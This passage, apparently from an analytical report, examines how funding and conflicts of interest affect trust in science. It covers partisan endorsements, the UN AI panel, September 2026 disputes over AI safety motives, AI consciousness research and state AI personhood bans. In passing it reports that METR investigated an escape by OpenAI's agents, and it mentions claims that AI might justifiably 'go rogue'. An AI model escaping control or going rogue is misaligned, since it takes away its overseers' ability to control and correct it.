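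Trump supporters who read about Nature's endorsement of Biden rated the journal 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed, and 0.63 lower for being unbiased, than Trump supporters who did not. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and social scientists usually call an effect of 0.8 large. Biden supporters who read about the endorsement rated the journal 0.11 higher for being informed, and their view of its impartiality barely changed. The endorsement did not noticeably change opinions of how Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic.

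The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, from Nature, the Mayo Clinic or news sites. Among Trump supporters, 37 percent of those who had not seen the endorsement asked for Nature's article. Seeing the endorsement lowered that share by 14 percentage points. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, and the information could have protected their health.

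Part of this reaction fits the Bayesian account. Trump supporters who had not expected Nature to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who already believed it had, as one would expect if people were learning something new about the journal. Oddly, though, the journal's reputation for knowledge suffered more than its reputation for impartiality. An endorsement reveals an editor's politics but is weak evidence of whether the journal understands vaccines. Perhaps Trump supporters thought that anyone who preferred Biden's approach must have misread the evidence.

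Seeing the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' ratings of American scientists in general, who had nothing to do with it. Their ratings were 0.13 standard deviations lower for being informed and 0.16 lower for being unbiased. These effects are small compared with the existing gap between Trump and Biden supporters. Among people who had not seen the endorsement, Trump supporters' ratings of American scientists were 0.76 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters' for being informed and 0.94 lower for being unbiased.

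Zhang measured everything in one sitting, so the loss of trust may have faded within days. The experiment also tested the effect of showing people the endorsement, which most Americans probably never heard of.

Other kinds of advocacy seem to damage credibility much less. In a 2017 experiment that Zhang summarises, Kotcher and colleagues found that when climate scientists argued for particular policies, neither they nor scientists in general lost much, if any, credibility. Zhang thinks the results differ because supporting a policy is a milder form of advocacy than telling people how to vote. This is plausible, but nobody tested the two kinds of advocacy in the same experiment, and the subjects and years differed.

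Research on vaccine endorsements has had similar results. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that in October 2020, about two-thirds of Americans who saw no endorsement intended to get a COVID-19 vaccine. An endorsement from Trump lowered that share by about nine percentage points and widened the gap between the parties. One from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised it by 5.5 points, about equally among supporters of both parties. When people heard from both men, Fauci's endorsement cancelled the drop caused by Trump's.

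Trump faced an election within weeks and would have gained from good news about a vaccine, so it was reasonable to give his endorsement little weight. But an endorsement that carries no weight should not change people's plans. To become less willing to get vaccinated, someone would have to think that Trump was more likely to endorse a bad vaccine than a good one, or that his involvement was a sign that politics had rushed the approval. Partisans say what helps them, which is sometimes true, so the common habit of treating a distrusted speaker's claim as evidence against it is usually a mistake.

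A political leader can persuade his own supporters. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 387 unvaccinated Trump voters, some of whom were shown short videos. Those who watched Trump endorse the vaccine were 85 percent more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get it. The estimate is rough because the sample was small.

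### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

The United Nations set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give governments a shared account of the evidence. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants, and they elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. According to the UN's *FAQ*, members must disclose any potential financial, professional or personal conflict of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

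Critics questioned the independence of the UN Scientific Panel on AI as soon as it published a preliminary report in July. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) noted that the panel named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. But the panel gave no amounts or conditions, and it had not published its members' declarations of interest. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke) argues that the panel can give governments a shared basis for policy only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy.

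The panel's need for outside money was predictable, because the resolution called for it to be supported from existing resources when the UN was running out of cash. When a reporter asked Secretary-General António Guterres how that could work, he said he had no doubt that funding would be found, according to a UN transcript.

On 25 September the British news outlet Byline Times made the more serious accusation that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after the investigation, as the headline indicates (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*).

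Financial ties are matters of record, and a conflict of interest means only that someone has a reason to favour one answer. To show that the ties changed the panel's conclusions, a critic would need evidence that it had softened, dropped or exaggerated something. Tucker and colleagues wrote that the missing information was "not evidence of capture" and that they did not doubt the members' integrity. They complained that the panel gave most prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which some of its best-known members study, without explaining how it ranked its topics. The ranking could be a considered judgement, or it could just reflect who was on the panel.

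It is not obvious which conclusion the donors would want. People with money in AI companies might prefer reassurance, but the panel put catastrophic risk near the front of its report. Some critics of the industry would reply that such warnings make its products look powerful. A reader who doesn't know which conclusion an interest favors can't correct for it and can only be less certain of the findings.

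Other critics thought the report protected the industry. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that its definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models, and feared that governments would copy this omission into their policies. The objection is to the text itself, so readers can assess it without knowing who paid for the report.

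The critics had ties of their own, which they disclosed. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published both critiques, had received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers who dismissed everyone with a connection to the panel or its funders would have to dismiss these critics too.

The UN also convened a separate AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in July and is easy to confuse with the scientific panel. Common Dreams reported that the commission's members included Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission's membership is not evidence about the panel's independence.

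Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, found that in April 2025 the government announced, without competition, a £720,000 contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was his role as chair. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British funding programme that supports a project he leads at another organisation, LawZero.

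These overlapping roles are on the public record. Kahl claims that nobody has been shown to check how they fit together, not that they corrupted anyone's judgement. Such overlaps arise partly because expertise is scarce. When a government wants the most distinguished scientist in a small field, that person often already has several other roles in it.

### The campaigns over motives in September 2026

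People argued much more about who profits from AI risk research after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. His posts about the dangers of AI drew more than 170 million views. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that the public's attention to AI rose more in a week than in the previous year, though people can pay attention to a warning without believing it. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* asked who stood to gain from the alarm.

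Coxon gave up a job at one of the best-known AI companies, which makes his warning more credible than one from someone who is paid to give it. His resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, because it adds nothing to the technical case beyond what he saw at work.

On 21 September, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked the AI safety field, including organisations that evaluate AI systems. The group, which campaigns against what it regards as online censorship, said that a partisan class of experts was using fear of AI to gain control over the technology. One of its targets was METR, the nonprofit that investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents. The group pointed out that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the federal government, and that METR's chief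 executive has argued for open borders.

Readers can check both claims, but neither is good evidence that METR exaggerates risks. Views on immigration have no obvious bearing on how someone tests software. RAND's federal money comes from a government whose president has called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX", so that money would be an odd reason to exaggerate the risks. METR does have interests that could affect its findings. Frightened governments might make outside evaluations compulsory, which would give evaluators more work and influence. Evaluators also need developers to let them in, which gives them a reason not to be too harsh. Such organisations deserve scrutiny, as the article says, but most of the ties it lists do not show which way their findings would lean.

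The foundation's main free speech concern was that people were moving from policing online speech to governing AI. One example it gave was Aviv Ovadya, who sat on the committee that reviewed applications for an OpenAI grant programme on public participation in setting rules for AI. In 2021 he had sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to restoring or banning Trump's account, such as a seven-day delay before posts appeared. The article calls this lobbying for censorship. He did make the submission and sit on the committee, but "censorship" is a judgement about proposals that were stricter than restoring the account and looser than a ban. His past work is some evidence of his views on online speech, but not of whether he distorted any finding about AI.

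Four days later, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published an article about Anthropic's staff, *‘Suicidal Compassion’* (Sibarium, 2026). It focused on Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on the document Anthropic uses to train Claude's values. In a May 2025 blog post, Carlsmith had written that "near-term AIs might well be conscious" and that treating them as property could be a moral catastrophe. He compared the stakes to slavery but added, "I’m not saying AI is slavery". The article's headline says that Anthropic officials think AI might be justified in "going rogue" against people.

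Carlsmith's job and words are easy to verify, and readers can reasonably care about the moral views of someone who helps shape a widely used AI system. But a person can think AI systems may deserve moral concern without wanting them to escape human control. His view is also awkward for his employer, Anthropic, because a company that sells access to an AI system has little to gain from the idea that it owes the system pay or rights. The post is therefore hard to dismiss as marketing, although a reputation for moral seriousness might also help the company.

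The same day, Model Republic, a newsletter about AI politics, accused the accusers. For Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, the backlash was largely the work of industry insiders and political groups. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on Twitter and identify dozens of accounts that had promoted it. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and people connected with it have funded much AI safety work.)

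Each line of attack became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-backed political groups. One of these groups, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend more than $100 million on the midterm elections, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Johnston also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, including some on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

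The accounts' affiliations are the best-supported part of this analysis. The sudden increase in posts is weaker evidence of coordination, because people who sincerely disagreed with Coxon would also have posted more that week. Johnston searched for accounts pushing the narrative, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. He also did not run the same analysis on accounts that amplified Coxon's warning, which might have revealed a similar network of funded groups. He acknowledges that many organisations warning about AI are well funded and deserve scepticism.

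Matching language would be better evidence of coordination than timing, because people who react independently to the same news rarely choose the same words. Johnston reported in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026) that more than a dozen conservative influencers made suspiciously similar posts in January against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Even if they followed a script, that would show only that someone had organised the campaign, not that its arguments were wrong.

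By the autumn of 2026, people on every side of the AI safety debate had accused others of taking money for their conclusions. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes many competing factions rather than two opposing sides. A researcher who issues a warning can therefore be accused both of frightening people on behalf of wealthy donors and of advertising the power of the industry's products. The two accusations explain the warning equally well, and people can make either one without examining the evidence for the warning.

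In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, objects to experts with industry ties advising on the European Union's AI law. It argues that AI companies have spent years capturing academia to influence regulators indirectly. It concludes that the European Commission could not manage the experts' conflicts of interest and must avoid even the appearance of them. A strict rule against industry ties would make the advice easier to trust, but it might also exclude many of the people who have studied the most advanced models, because companies control access to them.

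## Pressures on AI consciousness research

AI consciousness research gets much of its money from a few private donors and from the companies whose products it examines. It grew out of the study of human consciousness, which already had trouble getting public funding. American scientists in that field have complained for years that federal agencies are reluctant to support them, and they disagree about whether to blame politics or poor communication.

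### Federal money and the word "consciousness"

Bradford, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning consciousness science and U.S. funding agency priorities*, attribute the shortage of U.S. grants for consciousness science mostly to how researchers communicate. Many scientists doubt that private experience can be studied experimentally, so grant reviewers may not take the subject seriously. The shortage of grants makes the field look less legitimate, which makes the next grant harder to win. Bradford and colleagues think researchers could break this cycle by describing their work in terms that reviewers from other fields understand.

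In a database of recent studies that claim to support or challenge a theory of consciousness, about 32 percent of the studies included an American site and about 75 percent a European one. Studies done only in the United States with government money made up just over 7 percent of the database, compared with over 34 percent for studies done only in Europe.

This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Only about 10 percent of the studies were conducted only in the United States, so if 7 percent of the whole database was both American-only and government-funded, the government supported about 70 percent of the American-only studies (7 ÷ 10). Europe-only studies can't have made up more than 75 percent of the database, so European governments supported at least 45 percent of them (34 ÷ 75), which could be more or less than the American rate. The article also gives the figures in a notation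 that would mean governments funded only 7 percent of American-only studies and 34 percent of European ones. That would be a real gap, but it doesn't fit the article's explanation for the low American figure, which is that few studies were American-only. About a quarter of the studies gave no clear funding information.

In *Why Is Congress Afraid Of Consciousness?* (The Neuroethics Blog, 2019), Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, described an apparent reluctance at the NIH and the Pentagon's research agency to support projects that openly set out to study consciousness. He suspects the reason is political. Colleagues had told him they were wary of giving elected officials the impression that they were studying consciousness, and he had heard agency officials say similar things. He conceded that these were anecdotes and that he might be treating the agencies unfairly.

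If Moreno is right, applicants have a reason to hide what they study, as the NIH researchers targeted in 2003 did when they deleted "red flag" words. The advice from Bradford and colleagues is more innocent and should make proposals clearer. They tell applicants to drop jargon such as "qualia" and "supervenience", but to keep and define phrases like "conscious perception". They also urge applicants to match each programme's interests, and the officials they consulted named attention, learning, neurotechnology and the overlap between neuroscience and AI. An applicant who follows this advice far enough may end up with a good study of attention that leaves out the question about experience.

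The NIH no longer seems to avoid the word "consciousness". In April 2026 it approved a plan for a research network, *Establishing a Research Network To Guide Foundational Research on Human Consciousness* (2026), which 14 of its institutes, centres and offices support. But the NIH expects to make a single award of $600,000, in September 2027, from an annual budget of more than $40 billion. The money is for shared definitions, standards and training, not for experiments. The network will deal with human consciousness, and the plan mentions AI only as one of the disciplines that should contribute expertise.

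### Who pays instead

Private money funded Bradford and colleagues' own project. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Aligning Consciousness Research with US Funding Mechanisms* records a $234,000 grant for it. In March 2022, 20 early-career scientists met in Washington with four agency officials and seven researchers who had won federal grants. Eight projects then shared about $150,000 to collect pilot data for federal proposals. The team planned to compare the attendees' later success with that of similar scientists who had not attended. The 2024 article doesn't report that comparison, so it provides no evidence that the advice works.

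The most visible donor to AI consciousness research is Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on their giving. In 2025 it joined two other funders, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund, in the Digital Sentience Consortium. Freitas-Groff's *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced the consortium, along with fellowships and a call for projects. The Navigation Fund has since handed its part to the Astera Institute, according to Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

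A second call, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, closed in July 2026. It offered grants, typically of $50,000 to $2 million, and one- or two-year research fellowships worth $55,000 to $150,000 a year. A $2 million grant would be more than three times the NIH's planned award.

Longview says it prefers rigorous, open-minded work to advocacy. It wants society to avoid both sympathizing with machines that feel nothing and denying evidence that machines do feel. It also invites religious scholars, many of whom would probably doubt that a machine can have a mind. These are good signs that it would fund a study whatever the likely answer.

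Longview could still shift the field through its choice of people. Its ideal applicant has already shown an interest in "digital minds" and understands how the subject bears on catastrophic risk from AI. A neuroscientist who thinks consciousness requires a living body, and that the question of AI consciousness is therefore confused, is less likely to have that record or to apply. Longview is also less inclined to fund purely theoretical philosophy of mind, where much of the case for that view is made. Holman and Bruner's simulations showed how a funder can change a field's average opinion in this way even if no researcher changes their mind.

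Longview believes that the main obstacle is that too few people work on the subject, and that there is less than a tenth as much research as there should be on which features are associated with sentience and whether AI systems have them. It therefore pays for conferences, mentoring and career changes as well as research. Its career fellowships favor people who could not easily do the work without its money. This is a sensible use of a charitable budget, but it produces researchers who would have few other sources of support if they fell out with their funder.

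Longview also wants to fund public communication, including opinion tracking and work to establish trusted experts. A critic could fairly ask how those experts will be chosen. Scientists funded by a programme that also funds message testing on the public will find it harder to persuade a suspicious legislator that they aren't promoting a cause.

AI companies fund some of the research. Anthropic began a model welfare programme in 2025 to examine whether its systems might have interests that matter morally, and it has let some Claude models end abusive conversations. In April 2026 its researchers described structures inside a Claude model that resemble emotions and affect its behaviour, but cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. Longview notes that Google DeepMind has also hired people to work on these questions. Like other company staff, these researchers normally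 need their employer's permission to publish.

### The exclusion bills

Since 2022, legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills to rule out AI personhood, according to Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola's article *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026). The article counts four that had become law by September 2026, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

North Dakota probably shouldn't be on that list. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026), its legislators removed the ban from the bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws. That leaves three states with a ban. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it had not become law by September.

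Most, but not all, of the sponsors have been Republicans. In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, is introducing a Kentucky bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

AI was an afterthought in the early bills to deny legal personhood to nonhumans. In 2022 Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's bill, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Her bill became law, and it denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". Three months after voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to a river, Hunter Abell introduced a state bill that listed AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

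Since 2025 the bills have concentrated on AI, and some go beyond personhood. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It would bar anyone from treating them as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings", and they could not marry, own property or run a company. The official summary of the Missouri House's *HB 1746* contains the same phrase about living beings and the same prohibitions. Under both bills, a developer could not escape liability by labelling its system "aligned," "ethically trained," or "value locked". Wisconsin legislators considered a similar declaration. None of the three states had enacted such a declaration by September.

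Two legislatures are unlikely to have come up with the phrase "value locked" independently. Ohio's bill also defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term, which suggests that someone shortened a longer draft. Older bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy their definitions and a list of 11 excluded categories from Utah's law, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Copying is normal in American state politics and does not make a bill bad, but it means that a dozen bills represent far fewer than a dozen separate attempts to think about AI.

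### What the sponsors want

Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's proposal to ban AI personhood, gives two main reasons for it. His religious reason is that only people are made in God's image, and he holds that the law must separate what is sentient from "what will forever and always be non-sentient". His other reason is about responsibility. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) quotes him as wanting courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

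Other sponsors add further reasons to these. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Cody Maynard of Oklahoma told reporters AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and pointed to people trying to marry their chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* reports that North Dakota's sponsor feared groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to strip legislatures and courts of their power. Some legislators argue that the bills would protect children from unhealthy attachments to chatbots. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a report on the bills by Austin Smith, Caviola and Alexander, calls that claim "particularly tenuous", since a child's feelings about a chatbot don't depend on its legal status.

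According to the same summary, legislators heard little from experts on AI or consciousness. Evans's account of the Ohio debate supports this. The people he quotes discussed liability and definitions. They came closest to the science when Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity and privacy centre at Cleveland State University, suggested that the bill use "consciousness" instead of "sentience" because animals are sentient too. The summary also says that almost nobody organised against the bills. That is too strong for Ohio, where TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, opposed the bill.

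### A legal choice and a factual claim

Whether AI systems should be legal persons is for the law to decide. American law already treats corporations, ships and cities as persons for some purposes, even though nobody thinks a ship has feelings. A legislature can therefore grant personhood to companies and refuse it to software without making a scientific mistake, whether or not the choice is wise.

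There are serious arguments for refusing to give AI systems legal rights. Alexander and Caviola, who oppose the bills, accept that an AI system with property rights might accumulate wealth at people's expense, and that a company could create a huge number of artificial voters if AI systems could vote. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, bases the traditional limits on who has rights on a belief that human beings have natural rights because of how they were created. Voters are entitled to bring convictions like that to the decision. On the other side, an AI agent that could own property could also lose it, which might give it a reason to obey the law.

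Whether AI systems have experiences is a question of fact that a vote can't change. Defenders of Ohio's wording could reply that it only tells courts how to treat AI, much as the law treats everyone under a certain age as unable to sign a contract, however mature they are. That is a fair reading of "for all purposes under the laws of this state". But Claggett's "forever and always" goes further, and Ohio's wording has little legal effect. The forum post *Ohio House Bill 469* reports a search of Ohio and federal statutes that found no relevant use of "consciousness" or "self-awareness". The author speculates that the clause is meant to block future laws on AI welfare.

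Claggett's concern about liability doesn't require declaring AI non-conscious either. A separate section of his bill voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable. That section would make equal sense whatever researchers found, because it is reasonable to hold a company responsible for its software whether or not the software feels anything. The declaration settles the question of consciousness in advance and, like the other exclusion laws, sets no date for reconsidering it.

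The declaration may well be true of current systems. Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article and runs The Harder Problem, an AI consciousness organisation, says that no current system is a strong candidate under any leading theory. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. AI researchers have no special expertise in consciousness, so the survey records informed opinion at best. Still, a law that covers every future system should be based on more certainty than these estimates provide.

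The bills' critics have interests too. Rost and Caviola work on questions that the bills would declare closed. Liebman, who directs a law school's animal justice programme, would like courts to be free to recognise animals as persons.

### Testing the Dickey comparison

Rost argued in June 2026 that the exclusion bills could do to AI consciousness research what the Dickey Amendment did to gun research. In his account, the 1996 law did not ban research, but funding fell by 96 percent without enforcement because institutions "read the legislative signal". He acknowledges that the AI bills do not restrict research funding.

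That difference matters more than he acknowledges. The 96 percent refers only to the CDC's own spending on gun research. Congress had reserved the same sum for research on brain injury, so the agency kept the money but could no longer spend it on gun studies. The officials who then turned down gun studies were protecting their centre's budget. Nobody in AI consciousness research is in quite that position, because the legislatures of Idaho, Utah and Tennessee do not control Longview's grants, the NIH's budget or Anthropic's payroll.

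The Dickey Amendment was also vague, so the safe course was to fund no gun research. The laws that exclude AI from legal personhood are clearer. They govern who can hold rights, so a scientist in Salt Lake City can test a language model for signs of experience without breaking any rule, whatever the result. In this respect they are more like the rules on embryonic stem cells, which were clear enough for researchers to work around.

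A chilling effect would probably have to come through public universities, which depend on state legislatures. An administrator asked to host a centre for AI welfare might worry about appearing to defy the state's official position and suggest renaming it or opening it in another state. Academics in states with "divisive concepts" policies were more likely than others to tell Ruediger and colleagues that they had avoided a topic. But unlike the exclusion bills, those policies restrict universities directly.

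The laws could also reduce the demand for research. Utah bars its courts from recognising an AI system as a person, so evidence about the system's experiences can no longer support a claim of personhood there. Rost fears that bodies overseeing AI in health care, finance and the military will treat the question of AI consciousness as settled and stop asking for evidence. This effect would be gradual and hard to detect. It would also depend on judges upholding the laws, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers.

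Rost gives no example of a researcher, university or funder who dropped a project because of an exclusion bill. Longview's second call and the NIH's plan both came after three of the laws had passed, but the laws could still have had an effect, since neither the call nor the plan depends on those states and no one knows how many more projects there might have been. A direct test would compare the work of researchers at public universities before and after such a law with that of similar researchers elsewhere over the same years. This may be impossible for now, because the field is so small that Idaho, Utah and Tennessee might have only a handful of researchers.

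The bills may have drawn attention to the subject. The television host Stephen Colbert did a monologue about Ohio's ban on marrying an AI, and legal scholars now have new statutes to write about. Rost's comparison would be much stronger if a legislature added a spending condition, such as a ban on using state money to "promote" the idea that AI is conscious.

### Companies with interests on both sides

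Belief in AI consciousness could bring AI companies new duties, but it could also attract customers or let a company blame its product for harm. The companies have taken different positions.

Anthropic calls its model's moral status "deeply uncertain". This is a defensible summary of the science, but it also suits the company, which can appear morally serious without admitting to any particular duty. Anthropic has sometimes acted against its commercial interest, though. It recently banned customers from abusing its models, which is probably not just publicity, since the rule forbids something customers want to do.

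Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, took nearly the opposite view in August 2025. In the essay *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person*, he argued that existing systems showed no evidence of consciousness, but that developers would soon be able to build ones that seemed conscious. He feared that people would then campaign for AI rights, and he called work on AI welfare premature and dangerous. He advised developers to avoid designs that create the illusion of consciousness.

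Suleyman's advice on design makes sense whether or not machines can be conscious, because people can be hurt by falsely believing that a chatbot loves them. His objection to welfare research is harder to defend, because if the danger is that people will be fooled, they need research that helps them distinguish apparent consciousness from real consciousness. Microsoft also has an obvious interest in selling software that nobody has moral obligations to, although that doesn't make him wrong.

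Companies also control an important kind of evidence, which is what models say about themselves. Longview lists these self-reports among the methods for studying AI consciousness that it would like to support. But a developer can train a model to say that it suffers, that it feels nothing or that it isn't sure. Naaman and Pasquale (2026) point out in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* that a system can learn to cry for help when someone switches it off. If developers followed Suleyman and trained their models to deny any inner life, researchers could learn about the training from those denials, but very little about the model. The same would be true if developers trained a model to express thoughtful uncertainty.

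Mor Naaman, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, and Frank Pasquale, a professor of law there and at Cornell Law School, believe no test will ever settle whether AI is conscious. They think the debate is really about whether AI should have legal protection, and they want society to treat AI as not conscious to protect human rights. If the law protected machine speech, for example, software that writes without pause could drown out people. They also suspect technology companies want the power to create protected beings and then blame those beings for wrongdoing.

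Much of Naaman and Pasquale's argument is about rights, and it could persuade someone who thinks machines might feel. But they also state flatly that "the machine feels nothing", which is hard to reconcile with their view that science can't answer whether machines feel. They call the consciousness debate a "useless distraction", mainly because of what would follow if people accepted one of the answers. A funder who took their advice would be refusing to support research because of what it might find. They also offer little evidence about motives. They interpret Elon Musk's support for Anthropic's stand against cruelty to AI as calculated, mostly because he has shown little concern for people.

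In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, reach a similar conclusion but rely more on science. They argue that today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built. They also argue that even if these networks were conscious, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, which in their view requires a single subject that lasts over time and can feel pleasure and pain. One AI system may run as many copies at once, so it is unclear who the person would be.

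They also worry that AI agents could gain legal personhood without anyone deciding that they deserved it. They report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run by itself, which would give the agent many of a corporation's rights. They recommend keeping a human in control of every AI system and building "qualiaphobic" networks, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

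The conclusion suits Aguirre's institute, which wants people to stay in control of AI. Yet Hoel and Aguirre's proposal would require more research into AI consciousness, because nobody can design a network to avoid consciousness without some idea of which designs produce it. People who oppose AI rights therefore don't have to oppose the research.

The industry's lobbying also indicates its priorities. According to Evans, TechNet objected that Ohio's definition of AI was too broad and that its liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers. He mentions no complaint about the declaration that AI is not sentient, which would place no burden on TechNet's members.

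### The letter about integrated information theory

Scientists have also brought policy into their own disputes. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory, one of the best-known theories of consciousness, pseudoscience. The theory, devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a unified whole. This depends on the system's physical arrangement, not the program it runs, so a simple but highly connected grid of electronic switches could be slightly conscious, while an ordinary computer simulating a human brain would have almost no consciousness.

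That summer, journalists had covered the first results of an adversarial collaboration, in which people with rival views design a study together and agree beforehand what would count against each view. The study, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, compared Tononi's theory with another leading one. The signatories thought the coverage made his theory look far better supported than it was. They argued that the experiments had tested only side predictions and that nobody could test the theory's central claims.

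They also warned that public acceptance of the theory would affect the treatment of coma patients, abortion, the regulation of AI, stem cell research, and experiments on animals and lab-grown brain tissue.

The philosopher David Chalmers, who has his own doubts about the theory, compared calling it "pseudoscience" to dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute, and feared it would damage the whole field. Hoel, who did his doctoral research with Tononi, also criticised the letter. In 2025, the critics set out their case at greater length in Nature Neuroscience, where Tononi and his colleagues defended the theory as testable science.

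A theory's implications for abortion or AI have no bearing on whether it is true. They can be a good reason to report it carefully, since a premature headline about coma patients could influence a family's decision. The letter would be a case of distortion if its signatories had demanded more evidence for this theory than they would for one with more convenient implications. That is hard to establish, partly because the implications don't favour any one side. The theory might help opponents of abortion, but it also suggests that a model running on ordinary chips feels next to nothing, which would reassure AI companies and give anyone opposed to AI rights a reason not to challenge it.

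The letter may have put the signatories' own field at more risk than Tononi. One signatory, Megan Peters, had directed the Templeton-funded project to help consciousness scientists win federal grants, and a year after the letter she wrote with Bradford about the field's struggle to look legitimate. A reviewer who sees the word "consciousness" in a proposal may remember only that the experts accuse one another of pseudoscience. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) ask in the subtitle of *Consciousness science* what would happen "if we get there". A legislator who dislikes the field's conclusions could now quote 124 of its own researchers against one of its leading theories.

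## Pressures on AI risk research

AI risk research has far more money than AI consciousness research, but the money comes from much the same sources: a few philanthropies, the companies that build AI systems, and governments. The philanthropies multiplied their spending between 2024 and 2026, while the American and British governments changed what their AI institutes study.

### Who pays

AI companies employ many of the field's researchers and supply them with models and computing power. Their spending on safety is hard to measure because each company decides what counts as safety work. Some of this work, such as stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, also improves a product.

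The largest donor to AI risk research is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

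The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants or jobs, estimates what the other main donors give.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 72% | $1,000M | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M | 20% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $30M | 2% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | 5% | $100M | 6% |
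| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 14% |
| Smaller funders | $29M | 5% | $50M | 3% |

The $400 million for Coefficient Giving is an estimate from its public grants. Using its own figure of $351 million hardly changes the result, giving a share of 70 percent for 2025. But these totals leave out government funding, the companies' own research and direct donations, and they count some money twice when one funder pays another.

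Coefficient Giving's share is much lower under a broader count. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that donors spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) as on AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI. Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be 22 to 37 percent of that, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of work. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the share at 30 to 40 percent, but it counts only $336 million from Coefficient Giving since 2017, which is less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone.

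Economists have a simple way to express how concentrated a market is, and it works for donors too:

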